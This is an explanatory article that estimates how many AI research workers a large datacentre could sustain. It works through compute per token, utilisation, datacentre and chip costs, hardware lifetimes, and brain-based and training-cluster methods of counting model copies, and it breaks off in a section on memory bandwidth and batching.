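# Estimating how many AI research teams a large datacentre could sustain

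## The question and the units it is asked in

Companies that develop artificial intelligence are trying to automate their own research, and forecasters want to know how large a research workforce a datacentre could then sustain. They usually answer with a headcount. They estimate how many chips a sum of money buys and how many copies of a language model (a program that reads and writes text, and can operate other software through text) those chips can run, then convert the copies' work into an equivalent number of people. Published answers for similar hardware differ by a factor of a hundred or more, largely because forecasters disagree about how much computing it takes to do one person's work.

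Many readers will know the idea from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who envisions "a whole research lab in a data center". *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) reported the phrase from an interview for MIT Technology Review. The longer passage in The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments* is more cautious. In it, Pachocki expects to "kind of" have such a lab, with people still in charge and setting the goals.

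He also co-wrote, with 21 others, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). The paper estimates that the computing power of a single leading developer could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, whereas such companies now employ thousands. The estimate holds only if AI that matches expert researchers costs about as much to run as today's systems do.

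### The chain of calculation

Nearly all these estimates follow one chain. Money buys or rents accelerators, which are chips for AI computation such as Nvidia's GPUs or Google's TPUs. The accelerators do a certain amount of usable computing per day, and their owner gives some share of it to research. Dividing that share by the computing that one worker needs gives a number of workers, and the workers produce some amount of research. When the forecaster measures a worker in text, the middle of the chain fits on one line:

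workers = (N × P × u × 86,400 × s) ÷ (F × T)

Here N is the number of accelerators, P the peak speed of each, u the fraction of that speed achieved in real work, 86,400 the number of seconds in a day, and s the share of the computing that goes to running AI workers. In the denominator, F is the computing that one unit of text requires and T is the amount of text in one worker's day. The price and lifetime of the hardware determine N before the formula is applied. The formula does not estimate how much research a given number of workers will produce.

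Because the terms are multiplied together, their errors multiply too. If two terms are each uncertain by a factor of six, the answer is uncertain by a factor of up to 36.

### Computing power, tokens and parameters

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. *What will GPT-2030 look like?* (Steinhardt, 2023), a set of forecasts by a machine-learning researcher, lists the peak speed of Nvidia's H100 accelerator as about 2,000 trillion FLOP/s. That speed is for eight-bit numbers; with sixteen-bit numbers, which are more precise, the chip is about half as fast. Large companies own several generations of accelerator, so forecasters convert the whole stock into H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one H100. Some newer chips gain further speed from four-bit numbers, so how many H100s such a chip is worth depends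 on which number format the forecaster assumes.

Utilisation is the share of an accelerator's peak speed that real work achieves. No accelerator runs at its peak for long, and utilisation tends to be low when a model writes text, because the chip spends much of its time waiting for data from memory. In *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (2025), Denain, Ho and Sevilla of the research institute Epoch AI assumed a utilisation of 5% to 30%, based partly on their own estimates for two models, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-R1. They put OpenAI's hardware for running models at about 480,000 H100-equivalents, which would do roughly 8 × 10^25 FLOP a day at eight-bit peak speed. They counted on about 10^25, an eighth of that.

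Language models read and write in tokens, pieces of text that average about three-quarters of an English word. The computing needed for each token depends on the model's parameters, the numerical values that training adjusts. Many large models use only some of their parameters for any given token, and these are called the active parameters. To write one token, the model uses each active parameter in one multiplication and one addition, so a token takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter. OpenAI's GPT-3, an older model, used all 175 billion of its parameters for every token, which took about 350 billion FLOP. Epoch AI guessed that GPT-5 has 50 to 300 billion active parameters, which implies 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token. This range spans a factor of six, as does the range for utilisation.

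Training takes about three times as much computation per token as running the model. Processing the token takes 2 FLOP per parameter, and the backward pass, which computes how each parameter should change, takes about 4 more. The usual rule is therefore 6 FLOP per active parameter for each token of training text. Steinhardt gives about 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP for training GPT-3, which corresponds to about 300 billion tokens by this rule.

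Both rules are approximations that leave out the extra work of looking back over a long document, which matters for an agent that has worked on one problem for hours. Long documents also strain a chip's memory more than its capacity for arithmetic. Epoch AI accounts for this by lowering utilisation further, but concedes that a more careful model would count memory bandwidth (the speed at which a chip can fetch data) directly.

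### Three uses for the same chips

Training compute is the computing power used to produce a finished model. Inference compute is used to run finished models, including any that act as researchers. Experiment compute is used to test research ideas. Many of these tests are small training runs, so the 6-FLOP rule applies to them too.

A datacentre full of AI researchers needs at least two of the three kinds of compute. It needs inference compute to run the researchers and, unless they work purely by thinking, experiment compute to test their ideas. While a chip is doing one job, it is not available for the other.

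Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in 2025, with 44% used for inference and the rest for training and experiments. That 44% was also serving everyone who used ChatGPT. Epoch AI included all of it in its workforce estimate, and Chan and colleagues likewise start from all the output that OpenAI's inference compute could generate. To employ that many workers on research, a company would have to stop serving its customers or find the hardware elsewhere.

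The split of chips between research and paying users is a management decision, and companies change it quickly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September account of how the company uses AI in its own research, describes a case from August. After OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, the number of accelerators assigned to models of that class fell by 59.2% over the following week in the reinforcement-learning workloads it analysed. Other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. The chips stayed within research, so the episode does not show how readily a company would take them away from paying users. But it suggests that forecasters should treat the share s as the owner's choice and state which choice they are assuming.

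### A human working day in tokens

To convert a number of tokens into a number of people, a forecaster needs a rate at which people process tokens. The common choice is 380 words a minute, which Steinhardt arrived at by comparing several human speeds. People speak at about 160 words a minute, read at about 300, and can follow sped-up speech at about 400, and he cites a study by Korba for the speed of thought, 380 words a minute. At four tokens to every three words, this is about 500 tokens a minute, which is 8.3 a second or 240,000 in an eight-hour day. Epoch AI uses the same rate.

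This number is rough. According to Steinhardt, 380 words a minute describes thought as it occurs, in short fragments, and spelling the same thoughts out in full sentences would take about 4,200 words a minute. Language models mostly write in sentences. If the higher figure is the fair comparison, a human day comes to about 2.7 million tokens, and every headcount based on it shrinks elevenfold. Steinhardt preferred 380 because most of the other speeds fall between 300 and 400, which is a reasonable way to pick a round figure but doesn't measure how much thinking a day of research takes. He also suspected that the conversion from words to tokens is too generous, and his alternatives would raise the 240,000 tokens by between an eighth and a half. Models are also wordy, so each of their words conveys less than a word of human thought, yet some of what they write, such as computer code, would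 take a person far longer to produce.

The yardstick also distinguishes a running copy from an AI worker. A running copy is one instance of a model that is producing tokens. An AI worker is the amount of running AI that does what one person does in an eight-hour day, on tasks the AI can do. A copy that writes at the speed a person thinks, but runs all day, produces 720,000 tokens in 24 hours. The token yardstick counts it as three workers, and a faster copy as more than three.

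The word "year" can mislead in a similar way. The number of workers that can run at once depends on the hardware. A computing budget determines the total amount of work, which the owner can spread over many workers for a short time or a few for a long time. Steinhardt calculated that the computing used to train GPT-3 could instead have run the finished model for 9 × 10^11 tokens, or about 3,400 years of thinking at human speed. That could mean 3,400 copies for one year, or about 41,000 copies for a month. These years assume work around the clock. Counted in eight-hour days, seven days a week, the same computing gives more than 10,000 worker-years.

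Money spent renting accelerators pays for accelerator-hours, and so for worker-years, whereas money spent buying them pays for a number of workers running at the same time, for as long as the chips last. Two forecasters who start from the same sum and agree on every technical figure can therefore publish very different headcounts.

### Running time and finished work

So far we have defined a worker as a rate of producing text. Companies can most easily record how long their agents run. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor. OpenAI measures running time in agent-workdays. One agent-workday is eight hours of running time by one agent, regardless of what it achieves. In mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour.

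The figure stands for 24.8 hours of running time, added up over agents that work in parallel, including agents that other agents have started. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* explains why this is not equivalent to three extra researchers for every human one. An agent that spends eight hours making no progress adds as much to the total as one that spends eight hours fixing a serious bug.

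OpenAI's own success figures show how much running time can overstate finished work. In a second report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), the company estimated that by October its agents completed, on their own, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. The rate depends heavily on the kind of task. It was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. In the September report, OpenAI found that people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

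Longer projects may be harder still. Heaven reports a warning from Doug Downey of the Allen Institute for AI that error rates compound when a system chains several tasks together. On the other hand, an agent may finish in twenty minutes what would take a person all day. Agent-workdays therefore don't convert to AI workers at a fixed rate, and a forecaster who assumes one for one is making a claim about ability as well as hardware.

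### Four views

Forecasters disagree mainly about what to count. Some count running copies of a model, dividing the available computing power by what one copy needs and treating each copy as a researcher. Others count tokens, dividing the number the hardware can produce in a day by the number that corresponds to a day of human work. A third group counts experiments, arguing that the hardware a team has for testing its ideas limits its productivity, and so the computing power available for experiments limits the number of teams. Sceptics argue that no headcount measures output, because extra workers duplicate one another's efforts and cannot speed up steps that must happen in sequence.

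## From money to usable hardware

In all four views, forecasters start from a stock of chips that somebody has to pay for. Its size depends on the price of computing power, including a share of the network, building and electricity costs, and on how many years the chips stay in use. Forecasters roughly agree on the price of the chips, but much less on how long they last.

### What a gigawatt of datacentre costs

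The industry measures a datacentre's size by the electrical power it can draw. One gigawatt would supply around a million American homes. In May 2026, Amelia Michael and Ben Cottier of Epoch AI estimated the cost of a datacentre with one gigawatt of computing equipment, owned and run by a large American cloud company. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* gives their estimate as $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year in running costs. They assumed a simplified, hypothetical site filled with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of servers that holds 72 B200 accelerators. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the institute values real sites, divides the $38 billion into $26 billion for servers and network equipment and $12 billion for the building, land and utility connections.

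Epoch AI then spread the up-front costs over the years of use, with a formula that comes up below, and arrived at about $8.5 billion a year. Servers account for 60% of that. The other inputs it published are enough to work out the remaining parts roughly:

| Part | Up front | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Servers, including chips | $21 billion | $5.1 billion |
| Network equipment | $5 billion | $1.1 billion |
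| Building, land, utility connections | $12 billion | $1.6 billion |
| Electricity | – | $0.6 billion |
| Maintenance, staff, taxes, water | – | $0.3 billion |

(The rounded yearly figures add up to slightly more than $8.5 billion.)

In the electricity line, the equipment draws 71% of its maximum power on average, and cooling and other overheads add 14%. Over a year, that comes to about 7.1 billion kilowatt-hours, for which Epoch AI assumed a price of 8.34 cents each. Staff are only one part of the last line, so they account for less than 4% of the yearly cost. Chips make up most of a datacentre's cost, and leaving out wages and water has almost no effect on a forecast.

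Leaving out the building is a bigger mistake. The investment firm Bernstein also puts mechanical and electrical systems at close to a third of the up-front cost, according to an Investing.com article, *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*. Generators and turbines account for about 6% of the total, transformers 5%, backup batteries and similar equipment 4%, and cooling 4%. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* puts construction costs at $8 million to $12 million per megawatt in the United States and $5.5 million to $6.5 million in China. Epoch AI's $12 billion per gigawatt is at the top of the American range.

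Published costs per gigawatt depend on which power is counted. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) put the cost at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power in November 2025. The newer figure of $38 billion is per gigawatt of power for all computing equipment, which Epoch AI assumes draws 1.14 times as much as the servers alone. Dividing $44 billion by 1.14 gives $38.6 billion, so the estimate has hardly changed. Per gigawatt of power for the whole site, including cooling, the cost is about $30 billion. A forecaster who uses the wrong one of these three figures can be out by almost half.

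### The price of one H100-equivalent

To turn these costs into a price for computing power, we need the number of chips the gigawatt can power. Nvidia rates each B200 in these racks at 1,200 watts. Epoch AI multiplies a chip's rating by 1.74 to allow for the rest of the server and the network, which gives about 2,090 watts per chip, or 480,000 chips per gigawatt. Each B200 has about 2.5 times the peak speed of an H100, so the site holds roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents. Servers and network then cost about $22,000 per H100-equivalent, and the whole datacentre about $32,000.

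*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) contains the best-known forecast of this price. It is a supplement to AI 2027, a scenario of how AI might overtake human researchers within a few years. Dean projected $25,000 per H100-equivalent for 2025 and $20,000 for 2026. He labelled these figures "total cost of ownership", but they cover only servers and network equipment. His separate totals for spending on AI datacentres include buildings and cooling. Dividing those totals by the computing power he expected the industry to add gives a higher price.

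| | Servers and network | Whole datacentre |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus, March 2025 | $35,000 | – |
| Dean's forecast for 2025 | $25,000 | $36,000 |
| Dean's forecast for 2026 | $20,000 | $24,000 |
| Epoch AI's GB200 site, 2026 | $22,000 | $32,000 |

The first row comes from Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025). *Trends in AI Supercomputers* compiled data on about 500 large systems and estimated that the 200,000 Nvidia chips in Colossus, a machine owned by Elon Musk's company xAI, cost $7 billion, including their servers. The chips were H100s and the closely related H200s, so the price per chip is roughly the price per H100-equivalent.

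Dean's forecast for servers and network has held up well. Epoch AI's figure falls between his figures for 2025 and 2026. He expected the drop from Colossus's price because a B200 costs about 1.3 times as much as an H100 and is 2.5 times as fast. His price for the whole datacentre looks too low, but I wouldn't give the gap much weight, since I have only one stylised site to compare it with. Mistaking $20,000 for the full price would make a billion dollars seem to buy 50,000 H100-equivalents, when at $32,000 it buys about 31,000.

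A company that designs its own chips can pay much less. Dean estimated that in 2024 Google spent $22,000 per H100-equivalent, thanks to its TPUs, while Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and xAI each spent $36,000 to $39,000. He expected the gap to narrow in 2025, with all five spending between $20,000 and $23,000.

Epoch AI's yearly cost of $8.5 billion comes to about $7,100 per H100-equivalent, or 81 cents an hour if the chips are available every hour of the year. This is the owner's cost, before any profit, but most AI developers rent at least part of their hardware. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* allows a rough check on what tenants pay. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, said in testimony that its compute bill for 2026 would come to $50 billion, three times the 2025 figure. OpenAI therefore spent about $17 billion in 2025, when Epoch AI estimates it had 1.1 million H100-equivalents.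 That is around $15,000 a year each, or $1.70 an hour.

The comparison is rough because OpenAI's fleet grew during the year and included older, more expensive chips, and its suppliers take a profit. The $1.70 figure is also not a market price for 2026. Still, the comparison suggests that money spent on renting hardware may buy only about half as much computing as the owner's cost implies.

### Spreading the purchase over its life

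Suppose a company borrows $1 to buy hardware and repays it in equal yearly instalments over L years, at an interest rate r. An instalment due in k years is worth only 1 ÷ (1 + r)^k of the same sum today, and together the instalments must be worth $1 today. Adding up the series gives the size of each instalment, which economists call the capital recovery factor:

r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−L)

At 10% interest, the factor is 0.40 for a three-year life, 0.26 for five years and 0.23 for six. Hardware bought for $100 million that lasts three years therefore costs $40 million a year. A company that pays from its own funds bears the same cost, because it gives up what the money could have earned elsewhere.

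Halving the chips' life from six years to three raises their yearly capital cost by about 75% rather than doubling it, because a shorter loan costs less in interest. The site's total yearly cost rises by a smaller percentage, since buildings and electricity cost the same however long the chips last. With Epoch AI's prices and 10% interest, the total goes from about $8.4 billion to $12.9 billion, an increase of just over half.

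Epoch AI used a factor of 0.24 for servers and network, which corresponds to a life of five to six years at interest rates of 8% to 10%, and a factor of 0.13 for the building. It put the yearly cost at about $13 billion if the equipment lasted three years and $7 billion if it lasted seven. A budget of $8.5 billion a year would therefore support about 1.2 million H100-equivalents on a central estimate, but fewer than 800,000 if chips last only three years.

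### When lifetime changes the number of workers

Chip lifetime doesn't affect how many AI workers an existing datacentre can run today, because a chip that will fail in 2028 does as much work now as one that will last until 2032. Forecasters sometimes argue about lifetimes even when they only need to estimate current capacity.

How long the chips last determines how many worker-years a single purchase provides. The 1.2 million H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's site would supply 3.6 million H100-equivalent-years of computing over three years and 7.2 million over six, but the number of workers running at any moment would be the same. The value of the extra years depends on when the research has to be finished, so a company trying to beat its rivals by 2028 gains little from chips that still run in 2031.

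If a company spends a steady amount on hardware every year, the size of its fleet depends on how long the hardware lasts. With a six-year life, it has six years' purchases running at once, compared with three for a three-year life. The longer life less than doubles the fleet's computing power, because chips improve and the oldest ones contribute least.

The rate at which AI chips' performance per dollar improves is fairly well established. Dean assumed a rise of about 40% a year, and Tech Jack Solutions, a secondary source, reports an Epoch AI estimate of 37%. Separate evidence supports a similar rate. Epoch AI found that the price of AI chips per watt has stayed almost flat, and its *AI energy use* puts the gain in computing per watt at roughly 40% a year. Together, these findings imply that computing per dollar also rises by roughly 40% a year. Pilz and colleagues measured a slightly slower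 gain in computing per watt, 34% a year, for the leading supercomputers.

Suppose the computing power that a fixed budget buys grows by 40% a year, and this year's purchase provides 1 unit. Last year's purchase cost the same but provides 1/1.4 units, or 0.71, and the one before provides 0.51. A fleet whose chips are kept for three years therefore totals 2.22 units. Keeping chips for six years adds three older purchases, which provide 0.36, 0.26 and 0.19 units and bring the total to 3.04. Doubling the life of the chips thus makes the fleet only about 1.36 times as powerful. Even if chips lasted forever, the total would never exceed 3.5 units.

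This calculation counts only the money spent on new equipment, but the older chips also need space and electricity. Because the price per watt is flat, each year's purchase needs as much power as the last. Suppose the company buys one gigawatt of equipment a year, at Epoch AI's figure of $26 billion. A three-year fleet needs three gigawatts and a six-year fleet needs six. Housing and running each gigawatt costs about $2.5 billion a year, so the total annual cost is roughly $33 billion for the younger fleet and $41 billion for the older one. Per dollar of total spending, the older fleet has only about 12% more computing power.

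The comparison reverses when electrical power is the constraint. With the same number of gigawatts, the three-year fleet has about 1.47 times the computing power of the six-year one, though its owner must spend twice as much on new equipment each year. Lifetime also matters less when budgets grow. If spending on hardware doubles every year, as it did for the leading supercomputers that Pilz and colleagues studied, a six-year fleet has only about 5% more computing power than a three-year fleet.

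These points make the disagreement over hardware lifetimes less important. A forecaster who assumes a fixed yearly budget and shortens the lifetime from six years to three should cut the estimated headcount by about a quarter at most, whereas for a single purchase the same change halves the number of worker-years.

### How long chips last

The public argument is mostly about accounting. When a company buys a server, it deducts the price from its profits gradually, over the years it expects to use the server. This practice is called depreciation. According to The Primer Desk, an online briefing, Microsoft depreciates its servers over two to six years. In 2025, Amazon cut the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development, while Meta lengthened its own to five and a half.

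Critics think these periods are too long. The investor Michael Burry argued in November 2025 that a product cycle of two to three years doesn't justify depreciating chips over longer periods, and that the companies are overstating their profits. Depreciating $26 billion of equipment evenly reduces profits by $4.3 billion a year over six years, or by $8.7 billion a year over three.

But Burry's argument is about profits, and a depreciation schedule doesn't determine when companies switch chips off. They can keep using hardware after its book value reaches zero, or scrap it before then and accept the loss. Two other lifetimes matter for the number of AI workers. A chip's physical life ends when it breaks and isn't worth repairing, and its economic life ends when the owner would do better to run something else in its place.

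There is little public evidence on how long AI chips physically last, but what there is suggests that physical life is rarely the limit on their use. *Rearchitecting the Datacenter Lifecycle for AI*, by Stojkovic, Zhang and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin and Microsoft, models when to replace datacentre hardware. It assumes that a $375,000 server needs $5,000 of maintenance a year, or 1.3% of its price. The researchers also ran modern language models on V100s, which Pilz and colleagues describe as the most prominent chip in AI supercomputers between 2019 and 2021. These tests show that some V100s still work, but not how many have failed. Neither the tests nor the assumed maintenance cost gives a failure rate for chips that run near full load for years, as they would in a datacentre full of AI researchers.

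A chip's economic life is easier to reason about. If new chips offer 40% more computing per dollar each year, competition should lower the price customers will pay for an old chip by about 29% a year. The old chip would be worth about 36% of its original price after three years and about 13% after six. A shortage of new chips would slow the decline, and a large improvement in performance would speed it up.

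An owner who has already paid for a chip should keep running it as long as its work is worth more than its running costs. Epoch AI's figures can be used to estimate roughly how long that is. A new gigawatt of capacity costs $8.5 billion a year, so its work has to be worth about that much. The work of a three-year-old gigawatt is worth about $3.1 billion a year, and that of a six-year-old one about $1.1 billion. If the building would otherwise stand empty, the old chips have to cover only the $0.9 billion a year in running costs, which they can do for between six and seven years. If the owner could fill the space with new equipment, the old chips also have to cover the cost of the building. That brings the total to about $2.5 billion a year, which they can cover for a little under four years. Both camps in the depreciation dispute could therefore be right about different companies. Dean's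 assumption that chips are usable for roughly four years suits a company that is short of power.

### Research on when to replace hardware

Stojkovic and colleagues did a much more detailed version of this calculation. They let each generation of chip last from zero to ten years, with zero meaning that the company skips it, and compared the total cost of every combination in simulations that varied demand, prices and the rate of improvement. Their baseline was the five-year replacement cycle common for ordinary servers. That cycle was close to the cheapest for ordinary servers, but many alternatives were 15% to 20% cheaper for AI hardware.

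The best time to replace chips varied by generation. Replacing V100s with A100s as soon as possible saved money because the A100 was much more efficient. For most other generations before the B100, keeping the chips for more than six years was cheaper, and the cheapest plan skipped the B100 and B200 altogether. In the future scenarios, the best lifespan for a chip was eight years if hardware improves slowly, four to five if it improves at a medium pace, and three if hardware performance and model size both grow exponentially.

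These results support the cloud companies' long schedules, and three of the four researchers work for one of those companies. I don't think that explains the result, since they published their code and anyone can change the assumptions. But they assumed electricity prices of $20 to $40 per megawatt-hour, less than half of Epoch AI's $83, which makes old, inefficient chips look cheaper to keep. They also modelled a company that serves a given number of customer requests at the lowest cost. A company that wants to run as many AI researchers as possible on a limited supply of power would replace its chips sooner.

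Their measurements on real hardware are consistent with this. With a small one-billion-parameter model, an A100 did only about 18% less work per watt than an H100. With a 70-billion-parameter model, it did about a third as much as the H100. When purchase price was also included, the A100 beat the H100 by 8% to 23% on small models but was about half as good on the large one. Old chips keep their value if there are small jobs for them, such as sorting data, and a research company will have some of those. But the AI workers in most headcounts are copies of the largest and most capable models, which old chips are least suited to run.

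Models that use only some of their parameters for each token lost less speed on older chips than models that use them all. Older chips also slowed writing text less than reading the prompt, because writing needs less arithmetic. An agent that writes a lot may therefore run faster on an old chip than you would expect from the chip's peak speed.

Newer chips, on the other hand, may be better at running agents than their H100-equivalents suggest. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power measured by eight-bit speed grew 2.6-fold. If much of that difference comes from the chips themselves, hardware for AI workers goes out of date faster than the 40% rate, and the steady-budget calculation above overestimates how much work old fleets can do.

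### Downtime and utilisation

A chip that is broken or waiting for work costs almost as much as a busy one, because electricity is only about 7% of the yearly cost of Epoch AI's site. If chips are broken or idle 10% of the time, the cost of each useful hour rises from 81 cents to 90 cents, and the number of AI workers that a budget supports falls by a tenth.

A bigger problem is that chips run below their maximum speed. The 71% in Epoch AI's cost model is the average share of maximum power that the equipment draws. It does not measure utilisation, because a chip also uses power to move data and to wait for it. Dean assumed 40% utilisation for training, while Epoch AI's range for running models is 5% to 30%.

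One H100-equivalent running at peak eight-bit speed would do about 6.2 × 10^22 FLOP in a year. The owner's $7,100 buys about 3 × 10^21 FLOP at 5% utilisation and about 1.9 × 10^22 at 30%.

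## Counting the copies of a model that can run at once

The oldest way to estimate how many AI workers a datacentre could support is to divide its computing power by the amount one mind needs. This requires only those two figures, not a theory of how research works or a record of how AI systems behave on the job. Almost all the disagreement is about the divisor, which forecasters first based on the human brain, then on the computation used to train a model, and more recently on the memory a running model takes up.

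### Dividing by a brain

For most of the history of AI, the brain was the only known system that could do research, so forecasters such as Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil asked when computers would match it. Today, estimates of how many copies can run at once usually divide the available computing power by 10^15 FLOP/s, a figure that goes back to Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). After consulting more than 30 experts, Carlsmith judged that this much computing power is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as a brain does, given the right software.

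He compared several methods and relied most on one that estimates the computing needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce its abilities. It gives a range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Another method starts from a part of the brain that programs can already imitate, such as the retina, and scales the computing up to the whole brain. A third uses the brain's energy supply and the laws of physics to set an upper limit. He put the chance that matching the brain's abilities takes more than 10^21 FLOP/s at under 10%.

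These are estimates of what would be sufficient. A program that works quite differently from a brain might need far less. Carlsmith also assumed that the computer has all the memory and bandwidth it needs, which real chips often lack.

Epoch AI applied his figure to OpenAI's hardware, which it assumed could supply 10^25 FLOP a day. That is 1.16 × 10^20 FLOP/s, enough for about 116,000 brain-equivalents, or one for every four H100-equivalents. This is about 60 times smaller than Epoch AI's own token-based estimate of 7 million AI workers, although Epoch AI rounded it to 100,000 and described it as about 500 times smaller. If AI workers are counted in eight-hour days, 116,000 brain-equivalents running around the clock amount to about 350,000 workers, which narrows the gap to a factor of 20.

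That gap is small compared with the uncertainty in how many FLOP/s it takes to match one brain. The same hardware would support 11.6 million brains at the low end of Carlsmith's main range and 1,160 at the high end. If each brain required 10^21 FLOP/s, it would not support one.

Outsiders can also roughly estimate how much compute AI models themselves use. On Epoch AI's guess that GPT-5 takes 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token, a copy that writes at the speed a person thinks, 8.3 tokens a second, uses 0.8 to 5 trillion FLOP/s, which is 200 to 1,200 times less than Carlsmith's 10^15 for the brain. If a model of that size can do a researcher's work, the brain method undercounts the copies by the same factor. If the work takes a much bigger model, the two methods give closer results. Dean expected the best models of early 2027 to take as much compute to run as a model with 10 trillion active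 parameters. A copy of that size would use about 1.7 × 10^14 FLOP/s at human speed, a sixth of Carlsmith's figure. Dividing a datacentre's compute by what a current model uses therefore assumes that an AI able to replace a researcher will be no bigger.

### Copies from the training cluster

Forecasters can avoid guessing the model's size by asking how many copies could run on the chips that trained it. Holden Karnofsky made an early version of this argument in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, where he argued that AI systems could rival humanity in numbers. He used Ajeya Cotra's framework for estimating what it would take to train and run an AI with human abilities. He assumed that training takes 10^30 FLOP and that running one copy takes 10^14 FLOP/s, a tenth of Cotra's central estimate. Dividing the first by the second gives 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years, of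 running time for one copy. The computing used to train the first such system could therefore run several hundred million copies of it for a year, which Karnofsky put at 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population.

Karnofsky still had to assume a running cost. Lukas Finnveden got rid of that assumption in *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs*. Suppose a cluster trains a model with p active parameters on D tokens of text, and takes t seconds. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, training takes 6pD FLOP, so the cluster works at 6pD ÷ t FLOP/s. Writing a token with the finished model takes 2p FLOP. The same cluster can therefore write

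(6pD ÷ t) ÷ 2p = 3D ÷ t tokens a second.

The size of the model cancels out of the calculation. A cluster that trains a model on D tokens in t seconds processes D ÷ t tokens per second, and updating the model from them takes two-thirds of the computation. If the cluster runs the model without training it, it can process three times as many tokens per second.

For a training run of 20 trillion tokens that lasts 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, the rule gives 7.7 million tokens a second, enough for about 930,000 copies at human thinking speed. Since those copies never stop, they count as 2.8 million AI workers.

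The size of the model matters indirectly. Finnveden assumed 20 tokens of training text per parameter, a ratio taken from a model called Chinchilla. At that ratio, a bigger model needs more text and a bigger cluster to finish training in time, and that cluster can run more copies afterwards. If a developer trained for a year on a quarter of all the AI chips that then existed, about 10^21 FLOP/s, Finnveden calculated that the model would have about 11 trillion parameters, and that the same chips could run it to generate 23 million tokens a second. He treated this as a rough lower bound on what the world could run, because a smaller training run would produce a model that needs less compute to run and would leave more of the world's chips free to run it.

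Finnveden also argues that when AI systems first overtake people at research, their average token should be worth less than a second of a researcher's thought. The world's AI researchers together do far less than 23 million seconds of thinking each second, so by the time each token was worth a second of their thought, AI systems would already be doing much more research than people. The systems would make up for their weaker tokens by thinking for longer, dividing work into smaller pieces, or trying many solutions and keeping the best. If Finnveden is right, the first million copies of a model that can automate research will be worth much less than a million researchers.

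### Corrections for how models train and run

The rule assumes that chips work as efficiently when running a model as when training it. Dean put utilisation at 35% for pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, but at 10% for serving customers. With those figures, the estimate falls from 930,000 copies to about 265,000. Epoch AI's range of 5% to 30% for running models gives between about 130,000 and 800,000 copies. A company can recover some of this loss by running the model with less precise numbers than it used in training.

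Developers can also plan from the start for a model that takes less compute to run. In an example from Epoch AI, a developer trains a smaller model on much more text, which increases training compute a hundredfold but cuts the compute needed to run the model tenfold. The amount of text goes up a thousandfold, so by the rule, a cluster 100 times as large can run 1,000 times as many copies if training takes the same time.

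Reinforcement learning is harder to include in this estimate. The model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to the good ones. The cluster spends much of its time generating these attempts, which aren't included in the count of training text. Dean expected post-training, which includes reinforcement learning, to take 90% or more of training compute in 2027, up from 40% in 2024. If he is right, dividing the pre-training text by the length of the whole run would give an answer about ten times too low.

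Counting the tokens that the model writes during reinforcement learning avoids this mistake, but the multiplier of three no longer holds. If the model learns from everything it writes, each token takes 2 FLOP per parameter to write and 6 to learn from, so at equal utilisation a cluster that stopped learning could write four times as fast. But if utilisation is 10% for writing and 35% for learning, writing already takes more than half the time, so stopping the learning would less than double the writing speed. Average utilisation in this example is about 22%, close to the 20% that Dean assumed for post-training. If the company discards most attempts without learning from them, the cluster is already writing at nearly its full speed.

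Models trained this way also tend to think for longer before they answer. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, estimated that the chips used to train a new model could run millions of copies of it. Toby Ord pointed out in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that if developers improve their models by having them do 100 times as much computing per task, those chips can handle only 1% as many tasks on the day the model is ready. The number of running copies, as we have defined it, doesn't change, because either each copy takes 100 times as long over a task or 100 copies work on it together.

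In exchange, the company gets a better model. By Ord's rule of thumb, 100 times more inference compute improves a model about as much as 25 times more pre-training. The company could also do the extra thinking during training, by letting the existing model reason at length and then training a new one to reach the same answers directly, as DeepMind did with its Go program AlphaGo Zero. The finished model might then need little compute per task, so it could still handle many tasks at once.

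### Why memory limits writing

So far we have counted arithmetic operations and allowed for slow memory only by assuming lower utilisation. A model's parameters are stored in memory next to the processor, which has to fetch all the active ones each time it writes a token. *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (2026) gives a figure of only about two operations for each byte fetched. An H100 can fetch about 3.35 trillion bytes a second and do about 2,000 trillion eight-bit operations in the same time, or about 600 per byte. Running a single copy of a model would therefore use about a third of 1% of the chip's arithmetic capacity.

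The remedy is batching. The chip fetches the parameters once and uses them to write the next token for many copies at the same time. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives a formula for the simplest case, with one chip and short conversations. The time per token is the larger of two quantities:

- the size of the parameters in bytes ÷ memory bandwidth
- 2 × the number of parameters × the number of copies in the batch ÷ the chip's arithmetic speed

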